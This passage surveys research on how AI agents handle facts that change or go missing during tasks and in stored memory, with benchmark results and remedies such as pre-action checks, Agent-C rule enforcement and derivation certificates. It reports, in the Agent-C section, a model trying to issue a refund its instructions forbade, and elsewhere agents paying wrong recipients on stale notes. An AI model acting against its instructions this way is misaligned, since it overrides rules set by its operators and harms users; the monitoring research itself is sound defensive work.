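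The method also cannot reproduce a change that does not appear in the records or the reliable features. In week 8 of the simulated run, the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show the drop. The proportion of customers leaving had nearly doubled in a week, and the drop would have occurred without any of the added faults. The outcomes that revealed the drop became available only after 37 days.

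## Experiments on agents when facts change or are missing during a task

An experimenter can test whether an agent notices a change by giving it the same conversation twice and changing only the date of the last message, or by changing a web page while the agent is reasoning about it.

### Deciding when to look again

Cheng and colleagues tested whether assistants recognise that an earlier tool result may be out of date. Their dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. In each conversation, the assistant has already called a tool, and the user then asks something the assistant could answer from the earlier result or by calling the tool again, such as whether a flight booking still stands. Each conversation has three versions, with a small, medium or large time gap before the last question, scaled to how quickly the facts in that scenario change.

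At least five people judged each of the 5,592 cases. The researchers kept only the 3,016 on which the judges clearly agreed, so the models' errors were on cases with clear answers.

The score is the average of two rates. One is how often the model calls a tool when people think it should, and the other is how often it answers directly when people think it should. A model that always calls a tool gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. A model that makes 80% of the necessary calls but also calls a tool in half of the other cases scores 65%.

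None of the 18 models scored as high as 65%. They included OpenAI models such as o3 and o4-mini and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, the models had no information about how much time had passed, and the best scored just above 55%. Adding a timestamp to every message helped the OpenAI models and some larger Qwen models, but most models called tools more often, including when people thought they shouldn't. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, which suggests they used the number of messages as a rough measure of elapsed time.

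The written reasoning of the Qwen3 models helps explain the low scores. The models had information about time, but at most 3.2% of their reasoning texts mentioned a timestamp, and at most 16% contained any word about time.

Cheng and colleagues tried three remedies. A one-line reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with worked examples helped o3 and o4-mini substantially and most other models only slightly. The most effective remedy was further training with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the response that people preferred. Every model trained this way improved greatly on scenarios left out of the training data. These were open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how much the training would help larger models.

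*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower skill, choosing an action from a fixed list based on how much time has passed. The prompts describe a situation, such as a cached file with an expiry limit, but omit the elapsed time. Instead, the researchers fed the number of seconds directly into the internal activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained a small set of added parameters to use it.

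The model chose correctly in 93.1% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 55.1% without the time and to 33.2% when the researchers swapped in times from other cases, so its choices depended on the hidden number. Writing the time in the prompt instead, with similar training, worked better, with 98.9% accuracy. The hidden number helped little with quota resets when the researchers left those tasks out of training, and accuracy was only 50.7%.

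Even a small model can therefore learn to compare an elapsed time with a limit. This suggests that the models in TicToc failed mainly because they didn't attempt the comparison. For simple expiry checks, Siavoshian and colleagues still recommend ordinary code, which is more reliable and easier to inspect.

### Knowing the date and ignoring it

A related experiment from November 2026 used newer models. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a saved conversation in which a user had booked, say, a medical check-up for 6 May and noted that they should fast beforehand. The user then returned on 5 June and asked how to plan the evening. The booking record was still accurate, but the advice to fast no longer applied. The agents could call a clock tool. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, hy3 and qwen3-vl-plus,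 but none of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

After the date had passed, four of the five models checked the clock in 105 of 112 conversations, and the fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, never did. The automated judge could classify 92 of the answers that followed a check, and 42 of those still treated the event as upcoming.

The models usually made these errors despite noticing the date. The researchers examined 346 answers from the four models that show their reasoning, including some where the prompt supplied the date. In 342 of these, the reasoning stated that the date had passed, but 116 of the 342 still treated the event as upcoming. Some repeated, almost word for word, the user's old note to rest tonight and try again tomorrow.

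The researchers then gave the agents progressively more help and compared matched conversations with and without it.

| Help given | Matched pairs | Event treated as upcoming without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's message | 118 | 71 | 28 |
| Result of a clock call | 124 | 73 | 32 |
| A statement that the event date has passed | 123 | 73 | 0 |

A system can produce the last kind of help with one line of code that compares two dates, but it must first identify which date in the record matters. This is easy for a booking and harder for a note such as "the client is travelling".

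Models were no more likely to notice that the plan had expired after a longer absence. When the researchers supplied the clock result, the error occurred in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days. The error rate differed much more between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the error in 20 of 24 answers after checking the clock, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 21. Such error rates can become outdated with the next version of a model. All the conversations were invented and in Chinese. They asked for advice, so the experiment does not show whether an agent would also act on the expired plan.

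### When the screen changes before the click

Agents that operate a computer screen face a much shorter gap. They take a screenshot, reason about it and then click, but the screen may change before they do. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks.

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, estimated how often a change on the screen makes an action stale in that time. They ran two agents three times each on 100 tasks from OSWorld, a set of ordinary desktop jobs. By their measure, 17.4% of steps were stale for the agent using MiMo-V2.6-Flash and 17.2% for the one using Qwen3.8-27B.

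Most of these changes were probably harmless. The researchers counted a step as stale if the screen had changed, whether or not the change affected the button the agent was about to click. The monitor they added to cancel invalid clicks cancelled only 0.03 actions per task, although about 8% of steps still counted as stale. Halving the share of stale steps raised the MiMo agent's success rate by less than two percentage points.

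A separate test on 49 web tasks with moving content, such as live dashboards and games, directly measured how often the target changed before the click. This happened in 15.9% of the actions aimed at a particular spot with the monitor's cancelling function off, and in 3.6% with it on.

The study compared two ways to protect a click from screen changes. The simpler one, proposed in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, takes a second screenshot just before the click and cancels the click if the image has changed too much. The other, NightWatch, uses a small separate model to monitor the screen continuously. The model checks fixed conditions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or whether the target is still in the same place. Depending on the results, NightWatch interrupts the agent's reasoning, cancels the click, or signals that the screen is ready for the agent's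 next look.

| Agent and tasks | No check | Second screenshot | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, desktop tasks completed | 66.3% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| MiMo, stale steps on the desktop | 17.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| MiMo, web tasks completed | 39.5% | 33.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen, desktop tasks completed | 56.3% | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| Qwen, stale steps on the desktop | 17.2% | 13.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen, web tasks completed | 34.7% | 32.0% | 34.7% |

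Comparing pixels with a second screenshot lowered success on the moving web pages because it cannot distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that invalidates the click. A precondition check can therefore reduce an agent's success if it tests the wrong condition.

NightWatch's gain on web tasks is uncertain. When the researchers rebuilt the ordinary agent in their own software, with the same two-second pause, it completed 33.3% of tasks instead of 39.5%. That 6.2-point difference between two versions of the same method is larger than the 4.7 points by which NightWatch beat the original. The time savings on desktop tasks are more convincing, since time spent outside the model's reasoning fell by 33% with MiMo and 41% with Qwen.

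No check helps if the screen changes faster than the agent can reason, because every new decision is out of date by the time it is ready. But the delay alone doesn't determine the outcome. *One Step, Four Clocks* gives four examples with a moving balloon in which the delay between observation and decision is the same but the agent fails for different reasons. In one, the action arrives after the deadline for responding.

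### Checking a web page before each action

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on 14 cases, nine on pages they built and five on real websites. In some cases the layout changed, for instance when a rotating banner replaced one offer with another. In others a price or stock level changed, or a one-time code expired. Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three passed the five layout cases but failed the remaining nine.

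Those three agents identify a button by its entry in the page's code, so they still click the right button if it moves. Agents that click at screen coordinates hit whatever is now at that position. But identifying the right button doesn't prevent a mistake when the price beside it has risen above the user's limit.

The researchers set the pages they built to change while an agent was planning, and chose real websites because they change often, so these results do not show how often agents fail in ordinary browsing. One task was to report a share price that updates every few seconds, which is nearly impossible for an agent that reasons for ten seconds.

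The researchers added a pre-action check to one of the agents that had failed every case, a sample application from OpenAI. It works as follows:

1. When the agent looks at the page, the browser starts recording changes to its structure, text and relevant attributes, and to the size of visible elements.
2. The agent plans its action while the recording continues.
3. Immediately before the action, the software reads the record. If it is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

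The agent failed in all 14 cases without the check, but never failed with it in ten runs of each case. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per action and left an unprotected interval of about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning.

The zero refers only to wrong actions, and cancelling an action does not complete the task. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the check may stop the agent repeatedly on a page where advertisements refresh constantly, but they don't report how often this happens. The lower success rate with the second screenshot suggests that the check could considerably reduce the number of tasks completed on busy pages. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers let an agent submit an action with a condition and perform it only if the condition still holds, like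 a conditional write in a database.

### Checks between one tool call and the next

The same problem arises when an agent uses tools instead of a screen. Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench from 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, each of which needs at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks were vulnerable, meaning that one call reads something and a later call depends on it being unchanged. All their tests used GPT-4o.

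The first of three defences, each applied at a different stage, was prompt rewriting. Before the agent plans, a language model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check something early and use the result much later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, probably because the requests were so explicit that they left little choice of plan.

State integrity monitoring checks an agent's plan for pairs of tool calls in which the second could rely on an outdated result from the first. GPT-4o marks these pairs in advance, using the descriptions of all the tools. While the agent runs, a monitor follows its calls, and if the next one would complete a marked pair, the monitor stops that call and alerts the user. The method detected 25% of vulnerable cases on the benchmark's reference plans, but only 14% on the plans GPT-4o produced. Tool descriptions alone do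 not show what the user asked for or how the agent will use a result.

Tool fusing combines a marked pair of calls into one tool, so the agent no longer stops to reason between them. In the messaging tasks, this shortened the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Fusing doesn't work when the agent has to reason between the two calls. The shoe shop could fuse "read the payment ledger" and "pay if no refund appears", because a program can apply that rule, but not "read the customer's complaint" and "decide whether to pay", because the agent has to reason about the complaint first.

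With all three defences, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. Both figures are far below the 55 of 66 plans that the researchers judged vulnerable by hand. A monitor that catches 14% of 55 vulnerable plans would flag about eight, so the 12% may count only the cases the monitor detected. The shorter gap is therefore the study's clearest result.

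### Enforcing the order of tool calls

Some rules require an agent to do one thing before another, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules while the model is writing a tool call. A developer writes each rule in a small formal language. When the model proposes a call, a solver (a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold) checks whether the call would break a rule, given the earlier calls. If it would, Agent-C blocks the call and has the model generate another, up to a retry limit.

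The rules can also use current records. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a different account from the one used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund even though its instructions forbade it. Agent-C compared the requested account with the order record and blocked the refund.

The researchers tested Agent-C on simulated retail and airline customer service. Utility here means the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule.

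| Model | Rule compliance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The guarantee covers only the rules that someone has written. A rule that requires one step before another also doesn't limit how much time can pass between them. "Confirm the customer's identity before opening the order" is satisfied whether the confirmation happened a minute ago or yesterday, unless the developer adds a test of whether it is still valid. Even if a record is checked before the call runs, it can change between the check and the call.

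### Environments that change while the agent works

In many agent benchmarks, nothing changes unless the agent changes it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a smartphone simulation from Meta in which time passes while the model is reasoning, so a slow answer can arrive after the situation has changed. The simulated phone has 12 apps, such as email, calendar and taxi booking, and 101 tools. People wrote 800 scenarios, and the researchers made another 320 by adding faults and distractions to existing scenarios or by putting other agents in charge of the apps.

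In one scenario, the user asks the agent to message today's colleagues about who should order the taxi, wait three minutes, and order one itself if nobody replies. In another, the agent has to update the calendar if a friend suggests a different time for viewing a property. A program checks every action that changes something, and the timing of that action, against a correct sequence written in advance. On 450 runs that people had also graded, the program's verdict matched theirs 98% of the time.

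GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting completed the most scenarios, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive ones. Kimi-K2, the best open model tested, completed 21%. These overall figures combine several skills, including long searches in which nothing changes. The models date from 2025, and current ones may score much higher.

The environment also notifies the agent of important events, so Gaia2 mostly tests whether an agent responds correctly to events it is told about, which is easier than discovering a silent change. The tasks in *STT-Arena* (2026) instead contain hidden triggers that alter the environment or remove a tool when certain conditions of time, place or state are met, and the agent has to notice the change and make a new plan.

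*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) measures how long agents keep using commands that have stopped working. After the environment changed some of its commands, Qwen 3.6 27B called outdated ones an average of 3.67 times per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 2.38 times, Claude Sonnet 5 2.33 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. When the benchmark combined this change with other difficulties, Claude Sonnet 5's average rose to 5.32. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer outdated calls in that setting, but only because they gave up on tasks early, so a low count does not always mean that an agent adapted.

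Some tasks also require an agent to schedule actions for later. *Words to World* (2026) uses a simulated home where an agent may have to run a device for a set time, check the result, or cancel a scheduled action that has become unsafe. One problem it describes is a scheduled action that does not produce the required result in time. After scheduling an action, the agent therefore has to keep track of it and check that it worked.

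### Hiding old observations

Removing old results from the context might help agents that rely on them too much. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on agents that answer difficult questions by searching. The software keeps the five most recent observations and replaces older ones with a placeholder, but leaves the agent's reasoning and its record of tool calls in place. "Stale" here refers only to how many steps ago an observation was made, so its content may still be true and useful.

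The effect depended on the model and on the search engine. These results are for searches in a fixed collection of documents.

| Model and search engine | Accuracy with everything visible | With old observations hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, weak search engine | 28.9% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, strong search engine | 62.9% | 74.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, strong search engine | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch, strong search engine | 80.7% | 79.6% |

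Hiding old text helped most when the search engine found good evidence but the model had trouble separating it from everything else. Stronger models could already ignore irrelevant text, and hiding old text sometimes removed evidence they needed. On a separate test with live web searches, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 72.8% to 68.0% when old text was hidden. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max gained 3.8 points on the fixed collection despite starting at 80.5%.

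The gains also required about 54 more tool calls per question from the Qwen3.5-35B agent. Those calls did not necessarily return newer information, because the software stores the text of each page for the agent to reopen. The experiment therefore supports hiding old text to reduce clutter. To protect against outdated facts, a system would have to consider how fast each fact changes, as TicToc's judges did, and fetch it again from the source.

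### When the information is missing

An agent may need information that was never recorded. In the medical check-up experiment, nothing showed whether the user had attended, missed or moved the appointment. Once the system told the agents that the date had passed, they stopped giving preparation advice, but 102 of 189 answers contained wording associated with the appointment having taken place. Su, Wang and colleagues counted these answers using a list of phrases that also catches cautious wording, so fewer than 102 made an unsupported assumption. Even with the outdated information corrected, the agents still had to recognise that they did not know the outcome.

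An agent that lacks a fact it needs can ask for it, decline to answer, or proceed on an assumption. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the choice between answering and declining. They gave models questions with retrieved documents and separated cases where the documents contained enough information for a definite answer from cases where they didn't. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered well when the documents were sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when they were not.

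Incomplete documents could even increase errors. The smaller model Gemma answered wrongly in 10.2% of cases without documents and in 66.1% with insufficient ones, apparently because some relevant text made it more likely to answer. But declining whenever the documents are insufficient would lose correct answers, since a model can sometimes fill the gap from its training. The researchers therefore combined a measure of sufficiency with the model's confidence to decide when it should answer. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

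A tool can also hide that information is missing. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) studied silent errors, in which a tool returns a wrong result without an error message. In one experiment, language models given a faulty calculator often accepted its wrong answers, even for sums they could do correctly on their own. They caught more of the errors when warned that the tool might be wrong. A calculator is a favourable case because the model can judge whether the result is plausible, but the shoe shop's agent has no similar way to notice that an order table has silently lost its returned parcels.

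*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on real bug reports that had been shortened to leave out important details. A simulated user had the full report and could answer questions. By default, the agents usually started work without asking, and they were poor at telling complete reports from incomplete ones. Requiring them to ask improved performance on the incomplete reports by up to 74% compared with working without any questions.

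The models in these three experiments date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current models. Asking the user also has a drawback that tests with a simulated user don't show, because a real user may be slow to reply or not know the answer. In the check-up experiment, the judge rejected six answers that had correctly dropped the expired plan, because they asked which event the user meant without giving any advice for the evening.

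## Experiments on agents that reuse stored information

The agents described so far had to notice changes within one conversation or task. Information kept after a task ends has more time to become outdated. A language model retains what it learned in training until someone retrains it, a document store may hold old pages alongside new ones, and an agent can reuse a note months after saving it.

### Knowledge from training and from document stores

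The history of a software library shows when knowledge of how to use it went out of date. A library is a collection of ready-made functions, and its maintainers sometimes deprecate a function, meaning they advise against using it and plan to remove it. The machine learning library PyTorch deprecated torch.gels in favour of torch.lstsq in August 2019, then deprecated torch.lstsq in favour of torch.linalg.lstsq in June 2021. Training data that includes programs from all these years gives a code model three names for the same operation, two of them out of date.

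Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 such replacements from eight Python libraries. They found 9,022 functions in public code that used an old name and 19,103 that used a new one. They cut each function off just before the line with the call, then had GPT-3.5 and six open models with at most 7 billion parameters write that line. All seven models suggested deprecated calls. The researchers attribute this to old calls in the training data and to the models having no information about deprecation when they write the line.

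The study's more successful remedy replaces a deprecated name with the new one as the model writes, then has the model complete the rest of the line. It fixed more than 85% of deprecated calls for every open model tested. Adding the new name to the prompt worked less well. Both methods need a list of replacements, which exists here because library maintainers publish their changes. The models tested are too old for their error rates to apply to current models, but there is still a supply of outdated examples. The study cites earlier research in which programmers eventually updated only 22% of outdated calls.

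A system that retrieves documents to get newer facts may also retrieve outdated ones. *HoH* (2025) tests this with 96,124 question-and-answer pairs and 219,463 documents, using a simulated search engine that holds both current and historical versions. Even though models could answer that they were unsure, they became highly prone to confident wrong answers when they read outdated documents. Joren and colleagues saw a similar effect with incomplete documents.

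Later studies used facts that kept changing. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, examined retrieval and further training under continuous change. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, tested 14 models on streams of changing facts and found that neither the models nor agent memory systems adapted reliably.

Better search would not remove all of these errors. In an experiment from *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash received all the evidence it needed for each of 306 questions and still failed 36. Judges from two families of language models agreed that in 16 of the 36, the model had relied on an outdated value instead of the current one. This error was most common on questions that required combining several conversations (10 of 14 failures, compared with 2 of 8 on questions about a simple update). Human annotators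 tended to find fewer such errors than the model judges, so 16 may be too high.

### Changes that a user only implies

A user's message can make an agent's memory note out of date without mentioning the subject of the note. In an example from *STALE*, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day. Months later, the user asks how to recover from a leg they broke playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes for a while.

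The benchmark contains 400 scenarios, which language models drafted and human experts reviewed and edited. Some involve a direct change, in which both messages are about the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Others involve an indirect change, in which news about one fact undermines another, such as when a user who cycles breaks a leg. The researchers placed both conversations in a history of up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), filled with unrelated chats.

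Each scenario has three questions, which makes 1,200 in all:

- A direct question, such as whether the user still commutes by bicycle.
- A question with a false premise, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- A practical request that mentions neither fact, such as a commute plan for this week.

The table gives the share of correct responses. LightMem is an existing memory system, and CUPMem is the method that the researchers propose.

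| System | Overall | Direct question, direct change | Direct question, indirect change | False premise, direct change | False premise, indirect change | Practical request, direct change | Practical request, indirect change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% | 92.0% | 69.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 71.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3% | 76.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 39.0% | 23.0% |
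| GPT-5.4 | 15.7% | 35.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7% | 30.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 17.8% | 52.5% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 23.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 68.0% | 91.0% | 89.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 32.0% | 43.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a memory system, recognised 92% of direct changes when asked about them explicitly, but corrected only 30% of false premises about the same changes. In many cases, it therefore accepted an outdated fact that it could identify as outdated when asked explicitly.

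LightMem's errors began mainly when it saved new information, not when it searched for it. It retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the false-premise questions, but when it did, 99% of its answers were still wrong. At the saving step, the matching old note was among the three most similar entries in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old notes for an update. Old and new notes then remained in memory together, with nothing to show which was current.

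CUPMem decides whether stored notes still hold when new information arrives. It extracts possible changes from each conversation, then searches for old notes about the same fact and notes in areas the change could affect. For example, a move to another city triggers a search of notes about commuting. A language model then keeps each old note, replaces it, or marks it as outdated or unresolved. When a question comes in, the system answers from active notes and blocks any premise that relies on an outdated one.

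CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from cases with false premises. On practical requests, CUPMem scored 32% and 43%, below Gemini's 71% and 55%, so blocking an old fact did not reliably lead to suitable advice.

Some scenarios also require a bold inference. In one, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot. The benchmark treats this as proof that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be travelling. The low scores on indirect changes may therefore partly reflect reasonable doubt.

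### StaleWorld and its control arm

In *STALE*, the assistant could infer the change from something the user wrote. StaleWorld, the benchmark Ren and Zhang built to study silent change, provides no such clue. Its 787 tasks run in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday services including Spotify, the payment service Venmo, email and phone contacts. An agent may have to find the user's most-played song, count unread emails, or send money to the owner of a phone number.

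The agent attempts each task in six episodes. Every episode starts from a clean copy of the databases, but the agent keeps its notes from earlier episodes. Between the third and fourth episodes, the researchers edit the databases so that the correct answer or recipient changes. The agent receives only the task and the services' documentation. In a stable control, the same agent attempts the task six times without any edit. The researchers prepared 3,608 versions of the databases and recalculated the correct answers, because correct behaviour after an edit would have been graded as failure against AppWorld's original answers.

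Success after the edit also depends on how hard the task is and how much the agent gains from practice. The researchers remove these influences with a difference-in-differences estimate:

effect of the edit = (after − before, with the edit) − (after − before, without it)

"Before" and "after" are the average success rates in episodes one to three and four to six. With ordinary retrieval memory, which shows the agent the saved notes most similar to its task, success fell from 78.4% to 18.4% in the edited world, a loss of 60.0 percentage points. In the stable world it rose from 78.6% to 83.4%, a gain of 4.8 points, as the agent accumulated useful notes. The estimated effect of the edit is the difference between these changes, −60.0 − 4.8 = −64.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −68.5 to −61.1. A before-and-after comparison in the edited world alone would have missed the improvement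 that the edit prevented.

The estimate assumes that, without the edit, success would have followed the same path in both worlds. This is plausible because the worlds are identical until the edit. The edit could make a task harder in itself, but an agent without memory lost only 2.8 points by the same calculation, so relying on old notes accounts for nearly all of the 64.8-point loss.

The next table covers 700 of the tasks. The certificates are Ren and Zhang's remedy. The last row shows a reference agent that always receives correct information about which notes have expired. An example of a wrong-target action is a payment to the previous owner of a phone number.

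| Memory | Success in episodes 4–6, stable world | Edited world | Effect of the edit | Token cost per success, edited world | Wrong-target actions after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.9% | −2.8 points | 3.5 cents | 1 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 83.4% | 18.4% | −64.8 points | 6.3 cents | 143 |
| Certificates | 80.7% | 70.6% | −9.7 points | 2.3 cents | 1 |
| Perfect knowledge of expiry | 80.7% | 71.9% | −8.6 points | 2.0 cents | 1 |

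In all 1,260 cases across the full benchmark where the agent with retrieval memory had solved a question before the edit, it gave the outdated answer afterwards. In 849 episodes of tasks that required an action, it acted on the wrong target 143 times, about one in six, including by sending money to the wrong people. It had made no such errors before the edit. It still completed 43.3% of these episodes correctly, compared with 37.1% for the agent without memory and 40.6% for the one with certificates, so an operator who tracked only completed tasks would have chosen the agent with retrieval memory.

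### How a derivation certificate works

Ren and Zhang's remedy stores the facts that justified a result together with the result. They call this record of facts a derivation certificate. In their example of a repayment for dinner, it works as follows:

1. At the first request, the agent looks up the phone number, finds the contact and the payment account behind it, and pays. The system saves the account along with the facts that led to it, namely which contact has this number and which account belongs to that contact. It also saves the means of looking these facts up again.
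2. When a later request matches the note, a program tests whether the saved account follows from the saved facts. This takes no lookup and catches notes that someone has corrupted.
3. The program repeats the saved lookups in the live contacts database. It only reads data and doesn't call the language model.
4. If every fact still matches, the agent sends the new payment to the saved account.
5. If the number now belongs to someone else, the system rejects the note and the agent works out the recipient again. If it succeeds, the system saves a new certificate.

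The benchmark counts the number's current owner as the right recipient. A real user who gives a friend's old number may still mean the friend, so a failed check on a payment would be a good reason to ask the user before solving again.

In the first episode after the edit, the check rejected all 537 certificates that had become invalid. Certificates passed the check in 4,615 cases across stable and edited worlds, and the agent never reused an outdated result in any of them. The reference agent with perfect knowledge of expiry did only 1.3 points better, so more accurate detection could have added little.

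Compared with having no memory, certificates mainly reduce token use. In the edited world, the agent with certificates used a third fewer tokens per success, but its success rate was only 1.7 percentage points higher. It did worse than the agent without memory in the first episode after the edit (65.7% against 70.1%), then better in the next two (73.1% against 68.3%), once it had saved new results.

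Repeating an identical task could turn memory into a lookup table, so Ren and Zhang put 56 tasks into one shared memory and reworded the requests. In the edited world, ordinary retrieval found the right note more than 95% of the time, but it failed often because those notes held old answers. Its success rate was 25.6%, compared with 91.7% in the stable world, and it made 73 wrong-target actions. Certificates had success rates of 79.8% in the edited world and 88.1% in the stable world, with no wrong-target actions.

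### Who writes the checks

The researchers wrote the certificates for the 700 tasks by hand, with one design for each family of tasks, but a deployed agent would meet tasks nobody had prepared for. In another version, the language model solves the task first and uses leftover model calls to write its own checking program. The system accepts the program only if it changes no data, finishes within 15 seconds, makes at least two lookups and takes clearly less work than solving the task again.

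Ren and Zhang had the model write checks for the remaining 87 tasks, for which they had prepared no certificates. It produced acceptable checks for 54 of them. Of 37 checks that should have failed after the edit, 34 did, and the other three overlooked a secondary condition. The success rate in the edited world was 55.9%, compared with 55.2% without memory and 36.8% with ordinary retrieval, and each success cost 23% less than without memory. Checks that miss 3 of 37 changes would be a weak safeguard for payments, although the misses led to no outdated answers in this test.

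### False suspensions, expiry times and missed changes

A false suspension is the rejection of a note that is still valid. To measure how often this happens, the researchers changed only irrelevant records, for instance by adding plays of other songs or payments between other people. The hand-written certificates produced no false suspensions in 3,271 checks. This result depends on the changes not touching any fact in a certificate. In Ren and Zhang's simulation comparing methods of checking, a similarly narrow check rejected 2.7% of valid results for ranking questions, while the full-state check rejected 41%.

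A simpler policy discards every note after a fixed time. Ren and Zhang compared this policy with certificates on 49 tasks over ten episodes, with relevant changes at irregular points and harmless ones in between. The certificate system in this test also identifies the changed fact for the model and replays an action's saved steps when the check passes. The cost index counts each database call as 1, each model call as 5 and each thousand tokens as 1.

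| Policy | Success after relevant changes | Model calls per episode during harmless changes | Overall cost index per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every note | 12.0% | 2.97 | 88.2 |
| Discard after 2 episodes | 69.6% | 7.05 | 112.9 |
| Discard after 3 episodes | 70.1% | 5.57 | 99.1 |
| Discard after 4 episodes | 65.8% | 4.87 | 91.3 |
| Discard after a failure | 70.1% | 2.98 | 75.6 |
| Certificates with replay | 89.1% | 0.94 | 58.9 |

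A short expiry time discards good notes when nothing has changed, and a long one keeps bad notes after a change. Discarding a note after it fails works about as well as the best expiry time, but someone has to tell the agent that the note failed, and by then the agent may already have sent a wrong payment. Certificates cost less partly because they replay saved steps, which an expiry policy could also do.

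Certificates for ranking questions cover only the list of items and the values of the previous leaders, so they can miss a lower-ranked item that moves into the lead. The researchers caused this change in 18 tasks, and the check missed it every time. Scanning the whole collection caught all 18 cases, still without calling the language model, but took an average of 27.6 lookups instead of 8.8. The main test's finding of no stale reuse therefore applies only to changes the checks could detect. The smaller check may be enough for a song title, but a payment to the largest creditor would justify the full scan.

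### What the simulation leaves open

Every task in the edited arm changed in a way that altered the right answer, so the results measure the damage from a relevant change, not how often such changes happen. By a rough calculation from the table of results, if only a share p of tasks had changed, retrieval would have succeeded in 83.4 − 65.0p percent of episodes and certificates in 80.7 − 10.1p percent. Retrieval would therefore have succeeded more often if fewer than about 5% of tasks had changed. It would still have made some irreversible mistakes, so the better choice would depend on how much harm they did, as in the rule for deciding when to check.

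The databases also did not change during each episode, so a check stayed valid until the agent acted, and the experiment could not measure the check-to-use gap. Ren and Zhang note that real services add network delays, request limits, lookups that themselves change something, and other users who write at the same time. Any of these could make a check slower, more expensive or less reliable.

The study tested two mid-sized open models from the Qwen family. The full benchmark ran on a model with 27 billion parameters. The other model, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, ran on a subset of 100 tasks and showed the same pattern but a smaller contrast in safety. After the edit, it made 35 wrong-target actions with ordinary retrieval, 18 with certificates and 19 without memory. The contrast of 143 to 1 thus depends on a model that rarely picks the wrong recipient by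 itself. The study did not test the largest commercial models, which might recheck an old note unprompted or rely on it just as readily.

### Checking at use or waiting for news

A certificate tests a note when the agent is about to use it, while many other memory systems revise notes only when new information arrives. Of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents*, 87 dealt with validating records, and most of these did so only implicitly, by filtering search results.

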